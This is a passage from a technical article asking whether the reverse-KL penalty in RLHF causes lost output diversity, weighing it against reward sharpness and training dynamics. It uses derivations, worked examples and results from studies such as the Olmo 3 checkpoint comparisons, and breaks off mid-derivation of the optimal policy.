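# Does the reverse-KL objective cause the loss of diversity and calibration after RLHF?

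## The RLHF objective and three explanations for lost diversity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people rate its outputs more highly. Developers have used it in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. After RLHF, a model usually gives less varied answers than it did before, and the probabilities it attaches to them are often less accurate. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists both effects among the method's limitations.

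A common explanation for the lost diversity is that the training objective penalises the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reverse KL is known in textbooks as "mode-seeking", because minimising it can fit one peak of a many-peaked target and ignore the rest. One rival explanation is that reward differences are so large relative to the penalty that the optimal distribution is itself narrow. Another is that training narrows the outputs before it gets near any optimum.

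This section treats a language model as a probability distribution over text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output. Korbak (2023) takes this view in *Aligning language models with human preferences* and shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, in which training moves one distribution towards another. We can then ask which distribution RLHF moves the model towards, and whether the model reaches it. For a prompt $x$, the model in training defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

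### The training pipeline

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the standard RLHF pipeline to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. They first did supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary next-token training, on about 120,000 posts with their summaries. They then built a reward model by giving the base model an added output that produces a single score, and trained it on roughly 64,000 comparisons in which a person had picked the better of two summaries. In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm raised the probability of the high-scoring ones. They measured how far the model being trained, called the policy, had drifted from a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model.

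The Bradley-Terry model relates the judges' comparisons to the reward model's scores. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen output and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course shows a variant from Llama 2 that also subtracts a margin $m$ inside $\sigma$, based on how strongly annotators preferred one output. Setting $m = 0$ gives the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding a constant to every score does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference and a gap of 3 to about 95%, so the more consistently the judges agree, the larger the gaps that fit their choices.

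The usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy, call it $\pi_{old}$, writes a batch of outputs. Each gets an advantage $\hat{A}$, which is its reward minus a baseline for that prompt. The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give the quantity that PPO maximises, summed over tokens, as

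$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{old}$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Once $\rho$ has moved past $1+\epsilon$ for a good token, or below $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one, the gradient for that token vanishes. Clipping therefore limits the size of a step away from the previous policy. It has nothing to do with the reference model, and it is no part of the objective that PPO is there to maximise.

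Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and without fresh samples. It starts from the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, which is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and solves that formula for the reward. Substituting the result into Bradley-Terry gives a loss in the policy alone:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

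If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges' preferences and there are enough comparisons, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum but approach it by different paths. A difference in diversity between them would therefore be hard to attribute to the optimum.

### The objective

RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

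Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, $x$ is a prompt drawn from it, $y$ is an output that the policy $\pi$ samples for that prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled prompts and outputs. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the increase in average reward needed to offset one unit of divergence.

Kirk and colleagues kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.05. Lambert recounts that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models instead chose a target value for the KL and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, so that runs with different random seeds ended at about the same divergence. Later practice went back to a small fixed value. Many recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker rather than a reward model scores the outputs, drop the penalty altogether,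 as do recent recipes for tool-using agents such as GLM-5. These recipes are not RLHF, but if outputs narrow in a run with $\beta = 0$, the penalty cannot be the cause.

### Entropy and the two directions of KL

The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The KL divergence of $a$ from $b$ is

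$$\text{KL}(a\ \|\ b) = \sum_i a_i \log \frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

which is zero only when the two are identical, and which generally changes when they swap places. When $a$ is the policy this is the reverse KL, an average over the policy's own samples. When the policy is $b$ it is the forward KL, an average over samples from the reference model or from whatever target the policy should match.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the policy gives them (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94 for the reference model and 0.39 for the policy, and the two divergences are

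$$\text{reverse: } 0.9 \log \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.05 \log \tfrac{0.05}{0.4} + 0.05 \log \tfrac{0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.39$$

$$\text{forward: } 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.4 \log \tfrac{0.4}{0.05} + 0.1 \log \tfrac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.61$$

If the policy then cuts the second answer's probability to 0.0001 and gives the difference to the first, the reverse KL rises only to 0.57, while the forward KL jumps to 3.07. The forward KL would be infinite if that probability were exactly zero. The reverse KL thus penalizes dropping an answer that is likely under the reference model much less than the forward KL does, and this asymmetry is the core of the case against the reverse KL.

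There is a complication that the usual telling leaves out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\ \|\ \pi_{ref}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{ref}(y)$$

For the policy at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the entropy is 0.39 and the expected log-probability under the reference model is −0.78. The reverse-KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, which favours spreading probability across outputs. The other term favours outputs that are likely under the reference model, and neither term in itself favours a single peak.

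### Where "mode-seeking" comes from

The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from approximate inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with a simple one. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide, under a family of divergences that includes both directions of KL. The best Gaussian sat on a single peak at one end of the family (the peak with more mass, which need not be the higher one) and spread over both peaks at the other end. Minka called the first behaviour mode-seeking, and used "zero-forcing" for cases where a zero in the target forces a zero in the fit. Course slides such as *Introduction to Machine Learning* now use "mode-seeking" for the reverse KL and "mass-covering" for the forward KL, next to a figure in which the fit must again be Gaussian.

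If the target has two identical peaks that lie far apart, the single Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL covers only one of them. A Gaussian that matches one peak exactly has twice the target's density there, so its reverse KL is $\log 2$, about 0.69, however far away the other peak is. A Gaussian wide enough to span both puts much of its mass in the valley between them, where the target has almost none, and its reverse KL grows with the distance. The forward KL averages over the target's samples, half of which come from the peak that a one-peak fit would miss. Its best fit therefore has the mean and variance of the whole mixture and is centred on the valley.

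Both fits are bad because a single Gaussian cannot have two peaks. Minka gives a similar discrete example, in which two binary variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent. Under the reverse KL it puts all its mass on (1, 1), while under the forward KL it puts 3/8 of its mass on pairs that never occur. An approximation free to set all four probabilities would match the target exactly under either divergence.

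GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their Gaussian fits behaved as the textbooks describe, but when they fitted a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome to a two-peaked target, both directions of KL recovered both peaks. A language model is much closer to this flexible case, because its form allows it to give two different answers 50% probability each. Lambert similarly says that the naive reading assumes a policy with one peak, although his own summary still labels the RLHF objective mode-seeking. Some of the textbook behaviour could still occur in a language model, because the network is finite and shares its parameters across all prompts, but showing this would take evidence beyond the Gaussian example.

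### Measuring diversity and calibration

Entropy over whole outputs is hard to interpret because it counts two paraphrases as different outcomes, so researchers mostly score the diversity of sets of sampled texts. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Per-input diversity is the score of the 16 outputs for one prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity is the score of a set containing one output from each prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but different answers to different prompts, has low per-input diversity and can still have high across-input diversity. Low across-input diversity means that the prompt hardly affects the output and the model writes everything in the same style.

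Three kinds of score are in common use:

- Lexical metrics count the distinct word sequences in a set, here of one to five tokens, with a correction because the raw count favours short outputs.
- Embedding-based metrics turn each output into a vector that represents its meaning and take one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.
- Inference-based metrics use a model that judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and rate a set as more diverse when it holds more contradictions and fewer entailments.

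A set of close paraphrases would score as diverse on the first measure and uniform on the other two. Output length confounds most of these metrics because RLHF models tend to write longer responses.

Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 80%, about 80 of them are correct. To compute expected calibration error, the usual summary, researchers sort answers into bins by probability, take the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A model can have no diversity and still be well calibrated, for example if it always gives the same correct answer with probability near 1.

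### The three explanations and their predictions

The KL penalty in $J$ measures the policy's distance from the reference model. The mode-seeking explanation concerns a second reverse KL, from the policy to the target distribution, which would maximise $J$ exactly. This second KL does not appear in the formula for $J$, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising $J$.

The first explanation is that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, because a policy that minimises the reverse KL to a target settles on a few peaks even when the target has many. Kruszewski and colleagues argue this most explicitly. They study RLVR with rewards from a proof checker, so their experiments do not measure RLHF, but they cite the earlier losses under RLHF as the same pattern.

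The reward-sharpness explanation attributes the lost diversity to the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings this target already has nearly all its probability mass in one place, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would be narrow. If so, the direction of the KL matters much less than the size of the reward differences relative to $\beta$.

Optimisation dynamics covers the effects of the training process, including sampling noise, step size, clipping and early stopping. Once the policy stops sampling an output, that output earns no reward that could raise its probability again. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes. Without a penalty, any split of probability among equally good outputs is optimal,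 so the training path determines which split the policy ends up with. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, another paper on RLVR rather than RLHF, argues that the reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. This is also a claim about the training path, because an optimum does not depend on the order in which training finds solutions.

| Change | Objective (reverse KL is mode-seeking) | Reward sharpness | Optimisation dynamics |
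|---|---|---|---|
| Raise β | Some recovery, but the policy still misses peaks that the target has | Diversity climbs towards the reference model's | No fixed relation; depends on how β alters the path |
| Use forward KL in place of reverse KL | Diversity recovers | Little change while reward gaps stay large relative to β | Change only if the samples or the gradient noise change |
| Add an entropy bonus | Partial relief | Diversity rises, because the target is flatter | Narrowing slows, most of all if the bonus is there from the start |
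| Multiply rewards by a constant above 1 | Peaks go missing at any scale | Diversity falls, as if β were smaller by that factor | Faster narrowing if updates grow |
| Multiply rewards and β by the same constant | No change | No change | Possible change, if update sizes change |

The explanations based on the objective and on reward sharpness overlap, because the optimum depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio. Halving $\beta$ gives the same target as doubling every reward, and $\beta$ is itself part of the objective. An experiment that varies only $\beta$ therefore cannot separate the two explanations cleanly. Comparing the trained policy with its target could separate them, since only the mode-seeking explanation requires the policy to be narrower than the target at the optimum. All three explanations can also hold at once, and the effects of a narrow target and a training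 path that narrows early would add up.

The entropy row is less decisive than it looks because an entropy bonus is, up to a constant, another reverse-KL penalty, with the uniform distribution as the reference. Adding the bonus therefore changes the target but not the direction of the divergence. With a bonus of weight $\eta$, the optimum divides reward differences by $\beta + \eta$ instead of $\beta$.

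The effect of changing the divergence is even harder to interpret. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty to the reference model produces a different family of target distributions, and that the gradient of the penalised objective is not in general the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Because swapping the penalty changes both the target and the way training approaches it, a clean test of mode-seeking has to hold the target fixed and change only the divergence being minimised.

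## How much diversity is lost, and at which training stage

People linked RLHF to lost diversity before anyone had measured it carefully. In 2022 the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was much more confident in its answers than its base model, and speculated that RLHF was the reason. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later explains that OpenAI had trained this model by fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not with RLHF. That kind of fine-tuning has no reverse KL in its loss, so this early example, which people still associate with RLHF, is if anything evidence that models can lose diversity in other ways.

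### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made the first careful measurement. Earlier papers had found losses in particular settings, using a single score based on word overlap. Kirk and colleagues compared their SFT and RLHF summarisers on 16 summaries per post. Per-input diversity was much lower after RLHF on the lexical and embedding-based metrics. They found no meaningful difference on the inference-based metric, possibly because competent summaries of the same post seldom contradict each other even before RLHF, so the score could not fall much.

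Across-input diversity also fell, but only slightly. The SFT model's lexical score was about as high for 16 summaries of one post as for summaries of different posts, probably because both scores were close to the metric's maximum. The lexical metric may therefore be too coarse to show differences here. Kirk and colleagues still read the drop as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. They found the same pattern in several sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. In initial tests on instruction-following models, however, they saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect this is because the metrics suit short texts and are affected by length, but their result is firmly established only for short summaries.

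They also scored best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 summaries with the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model used in RLHF, without updating the policy. Its across-input diversity was at least as high as the SFT model's on the lexical and embedding-based metrics, so selecting by this reward model does not, on its own, make summaries of different posts more alike. With GPT-4 as judge, best-of-16 summaries also beat the human-written references more often than the RLHF model's did.

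The comparison is too loose to show that the RLHF objective or its optimiser is at fault. Kirk and colleagues reported only across-input diversity for best-of-16, but the big loss was in per-input diversity. (Measuring that from sixteen best-of-16 summaries of one post would take 256 samples.) The two methods also select with different strength. Best-of-16 uses only the ranking of the scores, and it can raise a summary's probability at most sixteenfold because the summary must be among the 16 samples to be chosen. The RLHF optimum multiplies probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score divided by β, and has no such limit. The difference in across-input diversity could therefore come from the sharper target, the direction of the KL or the training path. The results don't point simply to the penalty either, since per-input diversity fell further when Kirk and colleagues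 raised β.

### Token-level and output-level diversity

Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline for diversity, so their comparison cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), measures the change in diversity at each step of the pipeline in a controlled setup. It distinguishes the diversity of the model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its complete outputs, which people often conflate. SFT and the reward-based step affected these two kinds of diversity differently.

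A model can have higher per-token entropy than another and still give less varied answers. Suppose every answer is 20 tokens long. One model chooses among eight topics with equal probability at the first token, and the topic determines every later token. The entropy of its answers is log 8, about 2.1 nats, or 0.1 per token. Another model always writes about the same topic but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at ten places. Its entropy is 10 log 2, about 6.9 nats, or 0.35 per token. The second model's per-token entropy is more than three times as high, although a reader would say that it always gives the same answer.

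Claims that a training stage "reduces entropy" call for caution, because a stage can make individual tokens more predictable without removing any topic. It can also remove topics while leaving plenty of choice between synonyms.

### Three training lineages of Olmo 3

Later work disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2, write stories from 53 prompts and found that DPO reduced diversity the most. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* instead finds the loss at SFT. As SFT on reasoning tasks continues, the model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but its chance of solving it in at least one of many attempts declines, and later reinforcement learning does not reverse this decline.

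Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the data and the checkpoint from every stage. Thirteen checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter scale, all descended from one base model, fall into three lineages:

- Think learns to reason at length before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR follow.
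- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT stage starts from the Think model after SFT and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. It then goes through the same kinds of DPO and RLVR stage.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR to the base model. It has six variants, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

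Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarisation and code to story writing and contested questions of value. They sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and removed the reasoning traces so that only the final answers counted. The table gives the average change in embedding-based diversity at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept at the end |
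|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is the net change after two rounds of SFT, because that lineage starts from the Think model after SFT. Instruct began its own SFT stage with 38% of the base model's diversity and finished with 62%, so the second round, on broader data, restored 24 of the 62 points lost in the first. DPO then removed 23 points, more than a third of Instruct's remaining diversity, compared with about a tenth in Think.

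The average embedding distance between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set contains (1 if all 16 are identical, 16 if none resembles another). It fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The steepest losses in Think were on questions about values (78%) and common misconceptions (79%).

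On story writing, lexical diversity rose in Think from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding-based score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Kirk and colleagues saw both fall, but they started from an SFT model. Base models tend to repeat themselves, as Peeperkorn and colleagues note, so the low starting lexical score may partly reflect loops of repeated phrases. Embeddings also miss some kinds of similarity. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories still converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity, and argues that the usual metrics are too superficial to detect this.

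### What the stages imply about the reverse KL

If the direction of the KL were the main cause, diversity ought to survive a stage that minimises a forward KL. SFT is such a stage. When the training answers come from a distribution $p$, the average SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\ \|\ \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the policy, so minimising the training loss means minimising the forward KL from the data to the policy. Yet Olmo 3 lost more diversity at this stage than at any other.

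Forward KL is mass-covering only over the answers that the data contain. If $p$ gives an answer no probability, a policy that keeps producing it gains nothing, and the probability it assigns there is taken from answers that do occur in the data. Reverse KL doesn't preserve answers missing from the target either. A policy that perfectly fits the writing of two similar teachers will be about as narrow as those teachers.

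Other evidence on SFT fits this account. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the diversity of model outputs with that of the target data and finds that outputs can be less or more diverse than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. Further fine-tuning can move diversity towards the target from either side, as expected of a procedure that matches its data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied the number of sources of synthetic training data and found that diverse sources mitigate the collapse. Together with the partial recovery in Instruct, these results make the composition of the SFT data a better explanation than the divergence for losses at that stage.

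The small losses under reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. The RLVR stage in Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, so someone who blames the penalty would also expect little loss there. The result does count against the broader claim that reinforcement learning is mode-seeking by nature, whatever the penalty. But the 93% for RL-Zero should be given less weight, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. The RL-Zero variants solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In story writing, a judge preferred their output to the base model's only about half the time.

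On GSM8K, Instruct's RLVR stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity, the largest loss at any single stage outside SFT. The KL penalty cannot have caused this loss, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the reward, which concentrates probability on the dominant correct method. The type of reward also seems to matter among the RL-Zero variants. The variant with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those with pass/fail rewards for code kept 88%.

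The DPO results are the best support for the reverse-KL explanation in these data. DPO's loss function is derived from the reverse-KL-regularised objective, diversity fell 23 points at this stage in Instruct, and Peeperkorn and colleagues found that DPO reduced diversity more than any other stage in older models. Karouzos and colleagues call DPO "mode-seeking by construction" and suggest switching to forward KL as one way to raise final diversity. But with the same loss function, diversity fell only 4 points in Think, and it rose slightly on three mathematics and code tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to narrow SFT, after which both answers in a training pair already lie close to the mode, so DPO has small gradients and little diversity left to remove. That is plausible, but a target made narrow by large reward differences would also produce the drop in Instruct, so the timing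 of the drop cannot show whether the narrow target or reverse KL's mode-seeking caused it.

Olmo 3 is also limited as evidence about RLHF, because none of its checkpoints went through a stage with a learned reward model and a KL penalty. Its reinforcement learning is RLVR, and DPO is only a stand-in for RLHF. The lineages differ in their preference data as well as their SFT data, so the comparison is observational. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition determines when diversity is lost but not its final level, since Think and Instruct finish at 38% and 34%. Two lineages, one of which starts from a checkpoint of the other, seem a weak basis for inferring a general floor.

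### Wrong answers and repeated right ones

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, which training should remove. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding-based diversity of all 16 outputs and then of the correct ones alone. If diversity falls as much among the correct outputs as among all outputs, the model has narrowed its range of correct answers, but if it falls only in the full set, training has mostly removed errors.

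The share of the fall in diversity that persisted among correct outputs varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests compliance with explicit formatting instructions; 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks; 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems; and below 10% on HumanEval, another such set. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 out of 16 answers right on average, and these amounted to 1.7 different answers by the Vendi score. Think and Instruct got about 15 out of 16 right, with a score between 1.3 and 1.6. The score cannot exceed the number of outputs in the set, so having fewer correct answers puts the base model at a disadvantage, and the true narrowing may be somewhat larger.

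This loss of diversity makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, such voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since 16 nearly identical answers provide hardly more information than one. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model worse. A model that has settled on a misconception repeats it across samples, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

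Narrowing among correct answers is also more informative about causes. The RLHF optimum multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so it keeps their ratio from the reference model. If a correct answer disappears, it must be because rewards differ among correct answers, SFT had already narrowed the reference model, or the policy has not reached the optimum.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, go further and argue that diversity without quality has little practical value. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but not what the program should do with it, and drew 32 programs per task from models of the Llama and Tulu families. A program is valid if it runs on all test inputs without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return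 identical outputs on every test. Their measure of "effective semantic diversity" is, in its simplest form, the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of samples.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models because they produced many more valid programs. But among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates. For example, suppose an SFT model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid ones, of which 12 are different. The SFT model's effective diversity is 8/32 = 0.25. The preference-tuned model's is higher, at 12/32 = 0.375, even though 16 of its valid programs are repeats.

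They found higher effective diversity in story writing too, using 100 prompts and a language model as judge. For each pair of stories, the measure multiplies the two quality ratings by the dissimilarity between the stories. If both ratings rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the score more than triples even if the stories are no more different. But the conventional embedding-based diversity of programs fell sharply, and so did the judge's ratings of how much the stories differed, before adjusting for quality.

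The study does not contradict the finding that preference tuning narrows outputs, but it shows that someone who needs many usable programs or stories may still be better off with the tuned model. Its comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning also does not measure RLHF. Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing Tulu models with Meta's own tuned Llama models because the pipelines differ, so this comparison relies on the Tulu 3 models. Those models went through DPO first, and their reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards (RLVR).

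### The effect of the chat template

All these measurements depend on the prompt's format. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and where the reply should start. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction on nine tasks, keeping the weights of five instruction-tuned models fixed. The bare instruction gave more diverse outputs in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task, often by a wide margin. For instance, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, the average embedding distance between its completions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

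Replacing the chat template's special markers with meaningless ones recovered only a little diversity, and plain-text speaker labels still reduced it. With the template, next-token entropy was lower early in the output, as if the direction of the reply were already set. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the structure of a chat with the narrow range of replies in the fine-tuning data.

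One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been through SFT but no preference training, and the template reduced its diversity on eight of the nine tasks. The template can therefore reduce diversity without RLHF or a reverse KL. Researchers usually prompt a base model without a template and a tuned model with one, so part of the apparent loss between stages could come from the template. Peeperkorn and colleagues checked for this by also giving the tuned models a plain text-completion prompt. The tuned models were still significantly less diverse than their base models on every metric, and the chat template typically lowered diversity further.

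Not every change of format restores diversity. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points on the hardest tasks, but the diversity of the final answers hardly changed. This is broadly consistent with the template result, since the model stays within the chat format. The finding also raises the question of whether a tuned model has lost the missing answers or just rarely gives them unless asked.

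### Default answers and the ability to give others

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separate these two possibilities. A model shows "default collapse" when its answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. It loses "steerability" when it can no longer give the opposing perspective even when explicitly told to. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options at opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested both copies on questions outside the training set. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, but DPO only to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only to Llama-3.1.

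Under SFT, default collapse came quickly, with the models choosing the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined during training, including on topics the training questions didn't cover. It declined later in free-form answers, so for a while some models could still argue for a position they no longer selected from a list. Dierking and colleagues found both default collapse and the loss of steerability under SFT, RLHF and DPO. In the RLHF and DPO runs, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

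Three methods with different losses had the same effect, which suggests that the one-sided signal is responsible. In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues computed the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly over the listed answers instead of estimating them from samples, so sampling noise cannot explain the collapse. The textbook form of mode-seeking cannot explain it either, because a model can divide its probability between two options in any proportion. The remaining explanation is a target that already favours one option, together with the effects of step size and length of training.

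Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where steering failed, the models could also no longer identify which of two answers expressed a given perspective. Less often, a model recognised the right answer but did not give it. A short round of SFT on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability in Llama-3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default largely survived. Some of this recovery may be transfer between closely related tasks, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. The training was also one-sided by design, whereas developers of deployed models combine many objectives.

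## What the reverse-KL objective asks for at its optimum

For a given prompt, reference model, reward and β, exactly one distribution maximises the RLHF objective, and it has a short formula. We can therefore calculate how diverse a perfectly trained policy would be without training one. Any loss of diversity we find this way is a property of that optimal distribution, not a result of sampling noise or early stopping.

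For a prompt with three possible answers, the reference model might give the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model might score them 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The first two answers are almost equally good and the third is bad, so a diverse and competent policy would drop the third and keep giving the first two.

### Deriving the target distribution

If the policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately, we can fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then

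$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

and the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for a constraint of this kind. Add $\lambda(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1)$ to the objective, differentiate with respect to the probability of each answer, and set the result to zero:

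$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{ref}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns the constant into a common factor, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{ref}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

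The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this solution is the only maximum. It is the target distribution.

In the example with β = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by $e^{1}$, $e^{0.9}$ and $e^{0}$ gives 1.36, 0.74 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, 2.30, gives target probabilities of 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β.

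| β | Target probabilities | Entropy | Average reward | KL(target ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59, 0.32, 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 removes the bad answer, as intended, but also cuts the second good answer's probability from 0.32 to 0.18. Lowering β further to 0.01 raises the average reward by less than 0.02 and nearly eliminates the second good answer.

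The same formula shows what training does on the way to the optimum. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. When we put this into $J$, the reference model's probabilities cancel and leave

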